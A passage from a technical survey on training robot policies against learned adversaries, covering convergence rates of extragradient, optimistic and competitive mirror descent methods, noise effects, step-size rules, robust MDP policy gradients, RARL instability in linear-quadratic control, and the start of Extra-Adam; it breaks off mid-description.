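The constant L limits the step size, usually to some fraction of 1/L. A game is strongly monotone if there is also a μ > 0 with

⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ|z − z′|²,

which holds when J has curvature of at least μ for both players. A bilinear game J = θᵀBω has no curvature, and what matters there is the singular values of B. These are the speeds k at which different pairs of directions rotate.

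Extragradient and the optimistic update have the same rates, up to constants. T is the number of updates and ε is the desired accuracy.

| Game | Point | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, B invertible | last | about κ log(1/ε) updates, κ = (k_max/k_min)² |
| Strongly monotone | last | about κ log(1/ε) updates, κ = L/μ |
| Monotone | average | error proportional to 1/T |
| Monotone | last | error proportional to 1/√T |

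Mokhtari and colleagues prove the first two rows for both methods. Gidel, Berard and colleagues show that for extrapolation from the past with η = 1/(4L), each update multiplies the bound on the squared distance by 1 − μ/(4L). For the curved game above, this guarantees that the distance halves within about 55 updates.

The ratio κ measures how much the speed of rotation varies across directions. The fastest rotation limits the step size for every direction, so the slowest directions converge slowly. If B has singular values 1 and 0.1 and η is 0.71, the distance to the equilibrium halves in about 5 updates along the fast pair of directions and in about 278 along the slow pair.

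For games that are only monotone, the 1/T rate for averages is the older result, and *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) derives it for both updates from the implicit-step view. The average is usually over the trial points. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, prove the 1/√T rate for extragradient's last point, with the added assumption that the derivatives of F change smoothly. Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, extend this rate to both methods and to players with constraints. The error in the last-point rate can be the equilibrium gap or |F|. Some papers report |F|² instead, which turns 1/√T into 1/T.

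The last row of the table seems to contradict the first, since bilinear games are monotone. But a bound for all monotone games has to cover games that rotate arbitrarily slowly. Suppose the players start at distance D from the saddle point and rotate at speed k. After T extragradient updates,

|F| ≈ kD · exp(−η²k²T/2).

|F| is small when k is large, because the exponential is tiny, and when k is tiny, because |F| was small to begin with. It is largest in between, at k = 1/(η√T), where it is about 0.6D/(η√T). Golowich and colleagues prove that this is the best possible last-point rate for any method that, on bilinear games, computes each point from the previous one by the same linear rule.

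The average does better because the rotation cancels out. Adding up all the updates zₜ₊₁ − zₜ = −ηF(z̃ₜ) on a bilinear game gives

F(average of the z̃ₜ) = (z₀ − z_T)/(ηT),

which is at most 2D/(ηT) in size, since the distance never grows. With D = 1, η = 0.5 and 10,000 updates, the worst case is about 0.012 for the last point and 0.0004 for the average.

For robot policies, the slower rate for the last point is the relevant one, because guarantees for the average of the points don't carry over to network weights. Sanyal and colleagues prove a 1/T rate for LookAhead, which uses one gradient per step, but that rate is also for the average, so it doesn't carry over either.

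### Noise

All of these rates assume exact gradients, and reinforcement learning has only estimates from simulated runs. On J = θω, suppose the estimates of the agent's gradient have independent errors with variance σ². Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020), in *Explore Aggressively, Update Conservatively*, show that the expected squared distance S from the saddle point then follows

S_new = (1 − η² + η⁴)S + (1 + η²)η²σ².

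With a fixed step size, S settles at σ²(1 + η²)/(1 − η²), which is 1.02σ² for η = 0.1 and approaches σ² as η approaches 0. Smaller steps barely reduce S because the pull towards the solution and the added noise are both proportional to η². Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues prove that no schedule of step sizes, fixed or shrinking, brings S to zero.

With curvature, as in a strongly monotone game, the pull toward the equilibrium is proportional to η, so smaller steps do reduce the error. If the steps shrink on a suitable schedule, the squared distance to the equilibrium falls as 1/t.

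Noise can also make extragradient diverge. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues, 2019) constructs a game from several independent copies of θω, where each gradient estimate uses one copy chosen at random. With two copies, the trial step and the update use the same copy half the time. The updated copy's squared distance from equilibrium is then multiplied by 1 − η² + η⁴, as in extragradient without noise. Otherwise, the update is plain GDA and the factor is 1 + η². The average factor is 1 + η⁴/2, so the players drift away from equilibrium. With ten copies, the trial step and the update match only one time in ten, and the method behaves mostly like GDA.

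Small batches of runs could cause a similar problem in a robot's training. If the trial runs happen to contain no falls, they provide little information about how the adversary will act when the robot is falling, even if the update runs contain many falls.

One remedy is averaging, which still works if the players stay in a bounded set. For extragradient, Gidel, Berard and colleagues quote the bound

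expected gap of the average ≤ R²/(ηT) + 3.5ησ²,

where R is the diameter of the set and σ² bounds the variance of the gradient estimates. The first term shrinks with more updates and the second is the price of noise. The best η gives a bound of about 3.7Rσ/√T.

GDA with averaging has a similar bound, R²/(2ηT) + η(M² + σ²)/2, where M² bounds the mean squared size of a gradient estimate, including noise. Gidel, Berard and colleagues, writing about image generators, point out that σ is much smaller than M in practice, which favours extragradient. Policy gradients can be far noisier. In the one-step game from an earlier section, the true gradient was 2 and its estimate had a standard deviation of 11. When noise dominates like this, M is close to σ and the bound for GDA is about 1.4Rσ/√T, so these bounds give no reason to prefer extragradient. When Gidel, Berard and colleagues tested methods on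 a noisy bilinear game with 1,000 dimensions, extrapolation from the past and alternating GDA, both with averaging, performed best.

The most direct remedy is to reduce the variance. Averaging N runs divides it by N. Chavdarova and colleagues do something cleverer when the data is a fixed set of n examples. They occasionally store a snapshot zˢ of both players and compute the exact gradient there. Each later estimate from a random example i is

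Fᵢ(z) − Fᵢ(zˢ) + F(zˢ).

This estimate is correct on average, and its noise vanishes as z and the snapshot approach the same point. Their method, SVRE, was the only one they tested that converged on their example. SVRE is harder to use with a simulator, because the runs change with the policies and there is no fixed dataset for computing an exact gradient.

### A long trial step and a short update

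Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues keep ordinary noisy gradients and give the two steps different sizes, η₁ for the trial and η₂ for the update:

z̃ = z − η₁F(z), z_new = z − η₂F(z̃).

On J = θω, the pull is now about 2η₁η₂, and the noise adds about η₂²σ². Shrinking only η₂ therefore reduces the noise faster than the pull. The two settings below converge at almost the same speed, but the second leaves about 80 times less squared error.

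| Trial step | Update step | Fall in squared distance per update, without noise | Squared distance left by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.99% | 1.02σ² |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.013σ² |

The error disappears completely only if the update step shrinks over time. The conditions are that Σ η₁η₂ is infinite, so that the total pull is unlimited, and that Σ η₂² and Σ η₁²η₂ are finite, so that the total disturbance from noise is limited. Equal steps can't satisfy all three. If F is linear, a fixed trial step and an update step proportional to 1/t make the squared distance fall like 1/t. For nonlinear F, the proved rate is only 1/t^(1/3), with trial steps proportional to 1/t^(1/3) and update steps proportional to 1/t^(2/3). At that rate, halving the squared distance takes eight times as many updates. The proof also requires |F(z)| to be at least some fixed multiple of the distance to the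 nearest solution.

In experiments by Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues, longer trial steps helped on a bilinear game and on a small image-generator model that isn't monotone, and made little difference on a strongly monotone game. A longer trial step is therefore fairly safe to try, as long as it stays well below 1/L.

### Fresh or reused samples

The trial step and the update can use separate samples or the same one. Yoon and Loizou (2026), in *On Same-Sample and Independent-Sample Stochastic Extragradient for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, show that neither choice is always better. Their examples add errors to the rotation field of J = θω in two ways. In the first, half of the samples also push the players inward with strength ρ, and the other half push them outward equally hard. In the second, half of the samples rotate at speed 1 + ν and half at 1 − ν. For small, equal steps, the expected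 squared distance changes by these factors:

| Samples disagree about | Fresh samples | Reused sample |
|---|---|---|
| inward or outward push | 1 + η²(ρ² − 1) | 1 + η²(3ρ² − 1) |
| speed of rotation | 1 + η²(ν² − 1) | 1 − η²(1 + ν²) |

Extragradient converges with fresh samples and diverges with reused ones when ρ = 0.8, and the reverse holds when ν = 1.2. The two-copy game of Chavdarova and colleagues corresponds to ν = 1, which is the boundary for fresh samples, so the method diverges slowly. Reusing the sample would make it converge, because the trial step would always move the copy that the update uses.

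The long trial step is more sensitive to sample reuse. It helps because applying F twice turns a rotation into an inward pull. The errors in the two applications are independent and average out when the samples are fresh, but they multiply when a sample is reused. In the first example, this turns the pull into an outward push if ρ is above 1, and a longer trial step makes it worse. Yoon and Loizou prove that on some monotone games the method diverges with probability 1 when it reuses samples, even with step sizes that guarantee convergence with fresh ones.

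They also update the general rates. On a bounded set, the gap of the averaged point falls like 1/√N after N updates with either kind of sampling, but reusing samples requires a limit L for every individual sample, not just for the average field. On an unbounded set, if the steps shrink like 1/k^α with α between ½ and 1, both kinds converge with high probability at a rate of 1/N^(1−α), which is always slower than 1/√N.

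Methods such as PPO learn only from current data, and the trial step changes both policies, so the update needs new runs, although the simulator can repeat the same starting states and random seeds. With stored data, the update can either reuse the trial step's samples or draw fresh ones. Nobody seems to have measured which kind of disagreement dominates in a robot's training, so fresh samples are a sensible starting point, especially if the trial step is long.

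### Choosing the step size

All the limits on η depend on L, which is unknown for a game between two neural networks. Choudhury (2025), in *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization*, studies two rules that adjust the step during training. The first fixes the trial step and computes the update step as

η₂ = ⟨F(z̃), z − z̃⟩ / |F(z̃)|².

The update moves z to the nearest point on the plane through z̃ perpendicular to F(z̃). If the game is monotone and z starts on one side of this plane, the saddle point lies on the plane or on its other side, so the move can't increase z's distance to the saddle point.

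On J = θω, this rule gives η₂ = η₁/(1 + η₁²), which makes the update equal to the implicit step. With a trial step of 1, each update halves the squared distance to the equilibrium, while ordinary extragradient makes no progress.

Choudhury's second rule is for games in which F changes faster where it is larger. It sets the step to 1/(c₀ + c₁|F(z)|^α), with constants that depend on the game, so the players take shorter steps where the gradients are large. The thesis also develops versions of the first rule for noisy gradients, with convergence guarantees for monotone games. In policy training, both rules would have to use noisy estimates of |F|.

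### Games that are not monotone

Neural-network policies generally don't give a monotone game, so none of the guarantees above applies to them directly. Some proofs need less. The Minty condition asks only that, for some solution z*,

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z.

This means that −F never points away from z*, however F behaves between other pairs of points. Under a closely related condition called coherence, *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that the last iterate of an extragradient-type method converges when the gradients are exact. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues prove convergence with noisy gradients when the inequality holds for every solution. When it holds only near one isolated solution, they prove that the players converge with high probability if they start close enough and the steps are small enough.

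The weak Minty condition goes further and lets F push the players away from z* to a limited extent:

⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ ≥ −c|F(z)|² for every z.

Putting this into the earlier expansion for the implicit step gives

|z_new − z*|² ≤ |z − z*|² − η(η − 2c)|F(z_new)|².

The distance is guaranteed to fall only if η is larger than 2c. Extragradient also requires η to be below roughly 1/L, so the condition is useful only when c is small compared with 1/L.

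The cycling game from the previous section, J = θω + c(θ²/2 − θ⁴/4), satisfies this condition with z* = (0, 0) and the same constant c. Let c = 0.1. With a fixed step size η below about 0.1, extragradient moves away from (0, 0), much as it does with small, shrinking steps. With η = 0.5, it spirals inward when started on the cycle. Lowering the learning rate, the usual response to unstable training, would therefore be a mistake here.

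Choudhury proves convergence under the weak Minty condition for a noisy method that needs one new gradient per update. The proof bounds the smallest expected |F|² along the run, so the guarantee doesn't cover the final policy. The thesis proves only local convergence for the step rule based on |F|.

None of these works shows that the return of two neural-network policies satisfies even a weak Minty condition. If the return did satisfy one, the theory would still lead only to a zero of F, which might not be a saddle point.

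### The cost in simulated runs

If every gradient needs new runs, extragradient uses two batches per update and the optimistic method uses one. With 20 runs per batch, 100 updates take 4,000 runs for extragradient and 2,000 for the optimistic method. On J = θω with η = 0.1 and exact gradients, both methods reduce the distance to the equilibrium to 0.61 of its starting value after 100 updates, but the optimistic method uses half as many gradients. With the best fixed step for each, extragradient needs 64 gradients to reduce the distance to 1% of its starting value and the optimistic method needs 22, although its best step of 0.5 is close to the convergence limit of 0.58.

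Noise narrows the gap between extragradient and extrapolation from the past. In the bounds from Gidel, Berard and colleagues, the noise term is 6.5ησ² for extrapolation from the past and 3.5ησ² for extragradient. With the best step size and B batches in total, the bounds become 5.1Rσ/√B and 5.3Rσ/√B respectively, which are nearly equal.

A method like DDPG computes its gradients from a critic and steps stored in a replay buffer, so extragradient's second gradient needs more computing time but no more simulation. With one update per simulator step, a training run of 500,000 steps stays at 500,000 whether each update uses one gradient or two. If the simulator takes most of the time, extragradient may add little to the total training time.

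A critic's forecast is less complete. The critic Q(s, a, b) estimates the return if the players take actions a and b now and then follow roughly their current policies. After a trial step, one can put the adversary's new action into the critic, but the estimate still assumes that the adversary returns to its old behaviour at the next time step. Fresh runs with the trial policies would include the change at every time step.

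### Competitive mirror descent

Yu, Gehring and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning: A Constrained Game-theoretic Approach*, forecast the opponent's move in a different way. Their method, competitive mirror descent, builds on competitive gradient descent, which computes how each player's gradient depends on the other's parameters. Let D be the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∇²θω J. In competitive gradient descent, the players choose their moves δθ and δω together, so that

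δθ = η(∇θ J + D δω), δω = −η(∇ω J + Dᵀ δθ).

Each player responds to the other's move in the same update. These are the equilibrium moves of a small local game that contains the gradients, the mixed term δθᵀ D δω and a penalty on large moves. Substituting one equation into the other gives

δθ = η(I + η²DDᵀ)⁻¹(∇θ J − ηD ∇ω J).

For J = θω, D equals 1, and this update is again exactly the implicit step. Competitive mirror descent allows constraints on the parameters by replacing the squared-distance penalty with one that suits the allowed set. If a parameter must stay between two limits, the penalty can keep every update within them.

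The same runs that supply the gradients also supply an estimate of D:

D = E[ R (Σₜ ∇θ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ)) (Σₜ ∇ω log ν_ω(bₜ | sₜ))ᵀ ].

The estimate needs no extra simulation, but it multiplies two noisy sums, so it is probably noisier than either gradient. D can also be large, with 25 million entries for two networks of 5,000 weights each. Iterative solvers avoid storing it by computing only its products with vectors, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that used this approach on image generators with millions of parameters.

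Their own experiment is much smaller. The system is a double integrator, essentially a mass moving along a line, with a position and a velocity. The agent and the adversary both use linear policies, the costs are quadratic, and each run lasts 15 steps. The exact equilibrium is known. Yu and colleagues compared competitive mirror descent with GDA and with a nested method that runs an inner loop of updates, using step sizes between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. GDA and the nested method diverged at step sizes above 10⁻⁵, while competitive mirror descent remained stable with larger steps and converged faster.

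This supports the claim about stability, but only for one two-dimensional system. The experiment didn't include extragradient or the optimistic update, and it measured convergence to the known solution, not performance under changed physics. Yu and colleagues left high-dimensional control tasks to future work.

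## Games in which policy-gradient training provably converges

Games between learned policies are usually not monotone, but researchers have proved convergence for those with finitely many states and actions and for those with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

### Why even a finite game is not concave-convex

The simplest policy is a table that lists the probability of each action in each state, so the parameters θ are these probabilities. Even then, J is usually not concave in θ.

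An agent's expected return J may not be concave in its action probabilities, because these multiply along a run. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 if it moves right in state 1 and again in state 2, and any other move ends the run with no reward. If θ₁ and θ₂ are its probabilities of moving right in the two states, then J = θ₁θ₂, ignoring discounting. J is 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so a concave function would be at least ½ at the midpoint, but J is only ¼ there. Similarly, if an adversary must act twice to topple a robot, and does so with probabilities ω₁ and ω₂, then J = 1 − ω₁ω₂, which is not convex in the adversary's probabilities.

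The agent can also get stuck. At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, although no policy is worse. The agent never reaches state 2, so it can't learn that moving right there pays off. Now let half of the runs start in state 2. The return becomes J = ½θ₂(1 + θ₁), and the gradient at (0, 0) is (0, ½), so the agent learns what to do in state 2 and then in state 1. In this version, every θ satisfies

1 − J(θ) ≤ 2 · max over θ̄ of ⟨∇J(θ), θ̄ − θ⟩.

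The left side is the agent's shortfall from the best return. The maximum on the right is the largest gain the gradient predicts from moving to another policy. So if the gradient predicts almost no gain, the policy's return is close to the best. This property, called gradient dominance, lets gradient ascent work even when the return is not concave.

For table policies in a finite game, an agent facing a fixed adversary has

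max over θ′ of J(θ′, ω) − J(θ, ω) ≤ C/(1 − γ) · max over θ̄ of ⟨∇θ J(θ, ω), θ̄ − θ⟩.

Both sides add up the improvements available in each state. The left side weights a state by how often the best response visits it, and the gradient weights it by how often the current policy does. The mismatch coefficient C, which bounds the difference, is the largest ratio over all states of the share of time the best response spends in a state to the probability that a run starts there. In the first version of the example, C is infinite because no run starts in state 2.

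Daskalakis and colleagues prove a version of this inequality for both players. A point where neither player can improve to first order is then an equilibrium, which rules out the false solutions described earlier. Training can still circle, as in matching pennies, where simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward even though gradient dominance holds for both players.

Gradient dominance doesn't imply the Minty condition either. Daskalakis and colleagues show this with a family of one-state games. In one of them, the agent plays action 1 with probability p and the adversary plays its action 1 with probability q. The game ends after a round with probability ½ if the agent played action 1, and always ends if it played action 2. With suitable rewards, the return is

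J = (pq − 0.1p + 0.1q)/(1 − 0.5p),

and the only saddle point is (0, 0). At p = q = 1, the agent's gradient is 3.8 and points away from the saddle point, while the adversary moves toward it at a speed of only 2.2. So ⟨F(z), z − z*⟩ is −1.6, where the Minty condition requires at least 0. In their experiments, extragradient reached the equilibrium of such games anyway, even from this corner. They left open whether it always does with a constant learning rate.

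### A slow agent and a fast adversary

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that plain gradient steps converge if one player learns much faster than the other. For robust training, the agent should be the slower player, so that the adversary stays close to a best response.

Both players use tabular policies mixed with a little random exploration, which keeps the variance of the gradient estimates bounded. They learn with REINFORCE from simulated runs. For a target error ε, the agent's learning rate is proportional to ε^10.5 and the adversary's to ε⁶. The number of runs needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, a mismatch coefficient, and the inverse of the smallest probability that the game stops at a given step.

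The theorem guarantees the agent's worst-case return only on average over all the policies from training. A policy picked at random from the run is therefore good in expectation, but the last one may not be. The theorem gives no guarantee for the adversary's policies.

The theorem's learning rates are far too small to use in practice. If the constants were 1, an error of 0.1 would require a rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for the agent and 10⁻⁶ for the adversary. With a gradient of 1, the agent would need about three billion updates to change one probability by 0.1. Daskalakis and colleagues say that the exponents in the theorem's rates can almost certainly be improved. The theorem is best read as support for letting the adversary learn faster than the agent, rather than as a guide to choosing the rates.

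### Extragradient with an entropy bonus

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, let both players learn at the same speed and get a guarantee for the last policies. They do it by rewarding each player for randomness. In a one-step game with payoff matrix A, where the agent plays the distribution μ over rows and the adversary plays ν over columns, the objective is

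μᵀAν + τH(μ) − τH(ν), with H(μ) = −Σ μ(a) log μ(a).

H is the entropy, which is largest when all actions are equally likely, and τ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus adds curvature to the game for both players, which the plain matrix game lacks.

The trial step is

μ̄(a) ∝ μ(a)^(1−ητ) · exp(η[Aν]ₐ)
ν̄(b) ∝ ν(b)^(1−ητ) · exp(−η[Aᵀμ]_b),

where ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The exponential raises the probability of actions that do well against the current opponent, and the power 1 − ητ flattens the distribution. The actual update starts again from μ and ν but uses the payoffs against ν̄ and μ̄. A second version reuses the payoffs from the last update for its trial step, as the optimistic method does.

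If η is at most 1/(τ + 2m), where m is the largest payoff in absolute value, each update of the first version multiplies a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current strategies and the solution by 1 − ητ. A larger τ speeds up training but moves the solution. The players converge to a quantal response equilibrium, in which μ(a) ∝ exp([Aν]ₐ/τ). Each player favours its better actions but still plays all of them.

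The matrix game from the first section, with rows (0, 3) and (2, −1), shows the size of this shift.

| τ | Agent plays row 1 | Adversary plays column 1 | Agent's guaranteed return | Updates to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 | no guarantee |

In matching pennies the bonus has no such cost, because the equilibrium is already as random as possible.

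With τ proportional to the acceptable error ε, the method approximates the original equilibrium to within ε in about m/ε updates, up to logarithmic factors. In general monotone games, plain extragradient achieves the same 1/T rate only for the average of its iterates.

For a game with many states, Cen and colleagues use this method inside value iteration. In each state, the players run the updates on a matrix of estimated action values. The value of the resulting pair of strategies replaces the old estimate for that state, and the algorithm then recomputes the action values. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/((1 − γ)³ε) updates, again up to logarithmic factors. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is a million. The number of updates barely depends on the number of states, although each update must cover every state.

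The theorem assumes that each player knows the exact average payoff of each of its actions against the current opponent. Cen and colleagues note that in 2021 Chen, Ma and Zhou built a version of the method that learns from samples.

### Gradient methods for robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent maximises its worst-case return over an uncertainty set 𝒫 of possible dynamics,

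Φ(π) = min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P).

Φ is neither convex nor concave, and it has kinks where the worst dynamics change. In the earlier wind example, Φ(x) = −(|x| + 1)² for a lean of x. The best lean is 0, but the slope just to either side has magnitude about 2, so we can't use a small gradient to identify good policies.

Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, get around this with a smoothed version of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

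Φ_λ(x) = max over y of [Φ(y) − (x − y)²/(2λ)].

For |x| ≤ 2λ in the wind example, the best y is 0 and the envelope is −1 − x²/(2λ). Its slope shrinks to zero as x approaches the best lean. Wang, Ho and Petrik prove that for table policies, a small gradient of this envelope implies a nearly optimal worst-case return. The envelope appears only in the proof. The algorithm itself repeats three steps:

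1. Find dynamics Pₜ in 𝒫 that bring J within εₜ of its minimum for the current policy.
2. Take a gradient step on the policy against Pₜ, and project the result back to valid probabilities.
3. Shrink the tolerance, so that εₜ₊₁ ≤ γεₜ.

The best policy found is within ε of the optimum after about 1/ε⁴ rounds, so halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds. This holds for any closed and bounded 𝒫, rectangular or not, because the proof assumes that step 1 succeeds, although step 1 is NP-hard in general. For convex rectangular sets, the adversary's problem also has gradient dominance, and gradient steps on the dynamics solve it in about 1/εₜ² iterations.

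This takes a lot of computation because the tolerance shrinks. At γ = 0.99, a thousand rounds shrink εₜ by a factor of about 23,000, which multiplies the bound on the work in step 1 by about 500 million. *A Single-Loop Robust Policy Gradient Method for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2024) avoids the inner loop by updating the policy and the dynamics together. It adds quadratic terms that keep each player near a slowly moving copy of itself. Like an ordinary quadratic penalty, these terms add curvature, but they vanish when a player and its copy are equal, so they don't shift the solution. For convex s-rectangular sets, the method also needs about 1/ε⁴ iterations, but each takes much less computation than a round of the double loop. It was also faster in the paper's experiments.

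Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, keep the double loop but replace the projected gradient step with mirror descent, a family of updates that includes multiplicative ones. Their theorem for table policies gives about 1/ε rounds, even for sets that are not rectangular. It requires each step size to be at least M/(1 − γ) times the previous one, where M is a mismatch coefficient of at least 1. They also report the 1/ε rate for softmax policies, which compute probabilities from unrestricted scores, as neural networks usually do.

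That condition seems too weak for problems in which the best policy is randomized. Suppose the agent takes the left route with probability x, and the adversary blocks one of the two routes, knowing x but not which route the agent has drawn. The adversary's choices form an s-rectangular set. The agent's worst-case chance of success is min(x, 1 − x), which is highest at x = ½. Let γ be ½, so that the steps at least double each time. If x starts at 0.9 and the first projected gradient step takes it to 0.4, the next step takes it to 1, and it then alternates between 0 and 1. The best policy found remains x = 0.4 however long training runs, so the 1/ε rate can't hold for every s-rectangular set. The small, constant steps of the 2022 method don't have this problem.

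Sets without rectangularity remain difficult. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Li and others that searches for the worst dynamics using projected Langevin dynamics, a gradient method with added noise. Wang, Ho and Petrik say that their results extend readily to r-rectangular sets, where a few shared components determine the dynamics.

Some uncertainty sets are so simple that training needs no adversary. Suppose the environment follows the standard dynamics with probability 1 − R and otherwise moves the agent to the worst possible state. Wang, Ho and Petrik show that this is an ordinary decision problem with the smaller discount factor γ(1 − R). With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.1, the agent could train with a discount factor of 0.891.

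### How RARL's alternation can destabilise a controller

Robots have continuous states, and the simplest continuous case is linear-quadratic control. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tested RARL's alternating scheme there and found that it can turn a stable controller into an unstable system. A one-dimensional example is enough to see why:

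x_new = x + u + w, u = −Kx, running cost x² + u² − c²w².

The agent chooses K to minimise the total cost, and the adversary chooses w to maximise it. As in Morimoto and Doya's pendulum, c (usually written γ in control papers) sets how heavily disturbances are penalised. Without an adversary, each step multiplies x by 1 − K, so any K between 0 and 2 is stable.

With an adversary, stability isn't enough. The adversary's problem has a finite answer only if

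√(1 + K²)/(1 − |1 − K|) < c.

The left side is the largest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances. At c = 5, K = 0.5 satisfies the condition with a value of 2.24, and K = 0.1 violates it with 10.05. If the adversary pushes steadily with w = 1, the state under K = 0.5 settles at x = 2, and the cost per step is 4 + 1 − 25 = −20, so the adversary loses by pushing. Under K = 0.1, the state settles at x = 10, and the cost per step is 100 + 1 − 25 = 76, which the adversary gains at every step for as long as it pushes.

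Now let RARL start from K = 0.1 and train an adversary of the form w = Lx. Starting from x = 1, the total cost is

| L | 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | approaching 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 5.3 | 9.7 | 40.6 | grows without limit |

Every improvement moves L closer to 0.1, where the state stops shrinking and the system is no longer stable. Smaller steps only delay this. In a similar example, Zhang, Hu and Başar used exact gradients and a step size of 10⁻¹⁰, and the adversary still moved directly toward the unstable region.

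A good starting controller doesn't always help. K = 1.6 passes the test with 4.72, and the adversary's best response to it is about w = −0.243x. If RARL then freezes this adversary and trains the agent, the running cost becomes

(1 + K² − 25 · 0.243²)x² ≈ (K² − 0.47)x².

For small K this is negative, so the agent gains from a large state, because the adversary's penalty for its push is larger than the agent's penalty for the error. The agent keeps lowering K until the state stops shrinking, at about K = −0.243. Zhang, Hu and Başar found the same kind of failure when each player made 100 updates per turn.

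RARL caps the adversary's force, which prevents this particular blow-up. With K = 0.1 and a cap of W, the state can never settle beyond 10W. The cap gives less protection to a robot that can fall over. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller.

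### The double-loop remedy

Zhang, Hu and Başar propose to train the adversary to its best response L(K) before every agent update, and then to take only one step on K:

K_new = K − η ∇K C(K, L(K)) Σ⁻¹.

C is the total cost, and Σ is the sum of x² over the run (a matrix when x is a vector). Dividing by Σ makes this a natural gradient step. If the first K passes the amplification test and η is small enough, then provably every later K passes it too and K converges to the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/N after N agent updates. The inner loop converges at a linear rate if it starts from a stable pair, and setting L = 0 is enough to ensure that it does.

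In the one-dimensional example, the largest step the theorem allows takes K from 0.5 to 0.647 in one update. The equilibrium K is 0.637, and the best K without an adversary is 0.618.

The remedy needs a starting controller that already resists disturbances. To find one, Zhang, Hu and Başar first reduce the amplification factor directly, estimating its slope by changing K slightly in each direction. In the example above, this would raise K from 0.1 to just over 0.204, where the factor drops below 5. After this step, even single alternating updates converged in their own one-dimensional example. They have no proof of convergence for this scheme, which takes less computation, and some other schedules failed even from a good starting controller.

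### Sampled gradients and neural networks

In linear-quadratic games, a noisy step based on an estimated gradient can cross the stability boundary with almost no warning. Without an adversary, the cost grows without limit as K approaches 0, so the rising cost gives clear warning of instability. With an adversary and c = 5, the worst-case cost rises only to about 5.1 times the squared starting state as K falls towards 0.204, and below that it is infinite.

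In *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solve this for tasks of fixed length. Their method estimates gradients from sampled runs, without a model of the dynamics, and they prove it reaches the global optimum with a finite number of samples while keeping a certain level of robustness throughout. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* also analyses global convergence in the linear-quadratic case, but for an actor-critic method.

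The theorems differ in what the learner has to know:

| Method | Policies | Information that the theorem assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Two learning rates (Daskalakis and colleagues) | tables | sampled runs |
| Entropy extragradient (Cen and colleagues) | tables | exact average payoffs |
| Double loop, robust decision process (Wang, Ho and Petrik) | tables | exact gradients, nearly worst dynamics |
| Double loop, linear control (Zhang, Hu and Başar) | linear | exact gradients, a robust starting controller |
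| Derivative-free, linear control (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | linear | sampled runs |

Sampling alone doesn't rule out a convergence guarantee, but neural networks are a bigger obstacle because gradient dominance depends on how the parameters set the probabilities. Even one softmax unit weakens it. Suppose the return is J = p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) and v is the parameter. At p = 0.001, the gradient with respect to v is also about 0.001, although the agent is 0.999 short of the best return. If the policy were a table with p itself as the parameter, the gradient would be 1.

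Sharing weights between states causes another problem. Suppose an agent should go left in one state and right in another, but its network gives both states the same probability p of going left. If the two states are equally common, the agent succeeds half the time whatever p is, so the gradient is zero everywhere. A table policy would succeed every time. A larger network could tell the states apart, but these theorems don't guarantee that gradient steps would find the right weights.

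Some theory covers policies that generalise across states. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gave the first quantitative analysis of policy gradients with function approximation in general two-player zero-sum Markov games. However, none of the convergence theorems above covers two neural networks trained on a simulated robot.

Some of the conditions are still useful as practical guidance. Starting runs from varied states lowers the mismatch coefficient and is easy to do in a simulator. The linear-quadratic results support starting with a controller that already withstands moderate disturbances, since one that is merely stable can fail against a strong adversary.

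## Running Extra-Adam inside an actor-critic

Extragradient and optimistic updates use the same step size for every weight in a network. Most people train neural networks with Adam, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. In 2018, Gidel, Berard and colleagues added an extragradient trial step to Adam and called the result Extra-Adam.

### Adam with a trial step

Adam keeps two moving averages for every weight. One averages the recent gradients g, and the other averages their squares:

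m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which makes their early values too small. Adam corrects this by dividing m by 1 − β₁ⁿ and v by 1 − β₂ⁿ, where n is the number of updates made to the averages so far. It then changes each weight by −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where m̂ and v̂ are the corrected averages and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

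Extra-Adam does this twice per update. With z = (θ, ω) and the game gradient field F, one update goes as follows:

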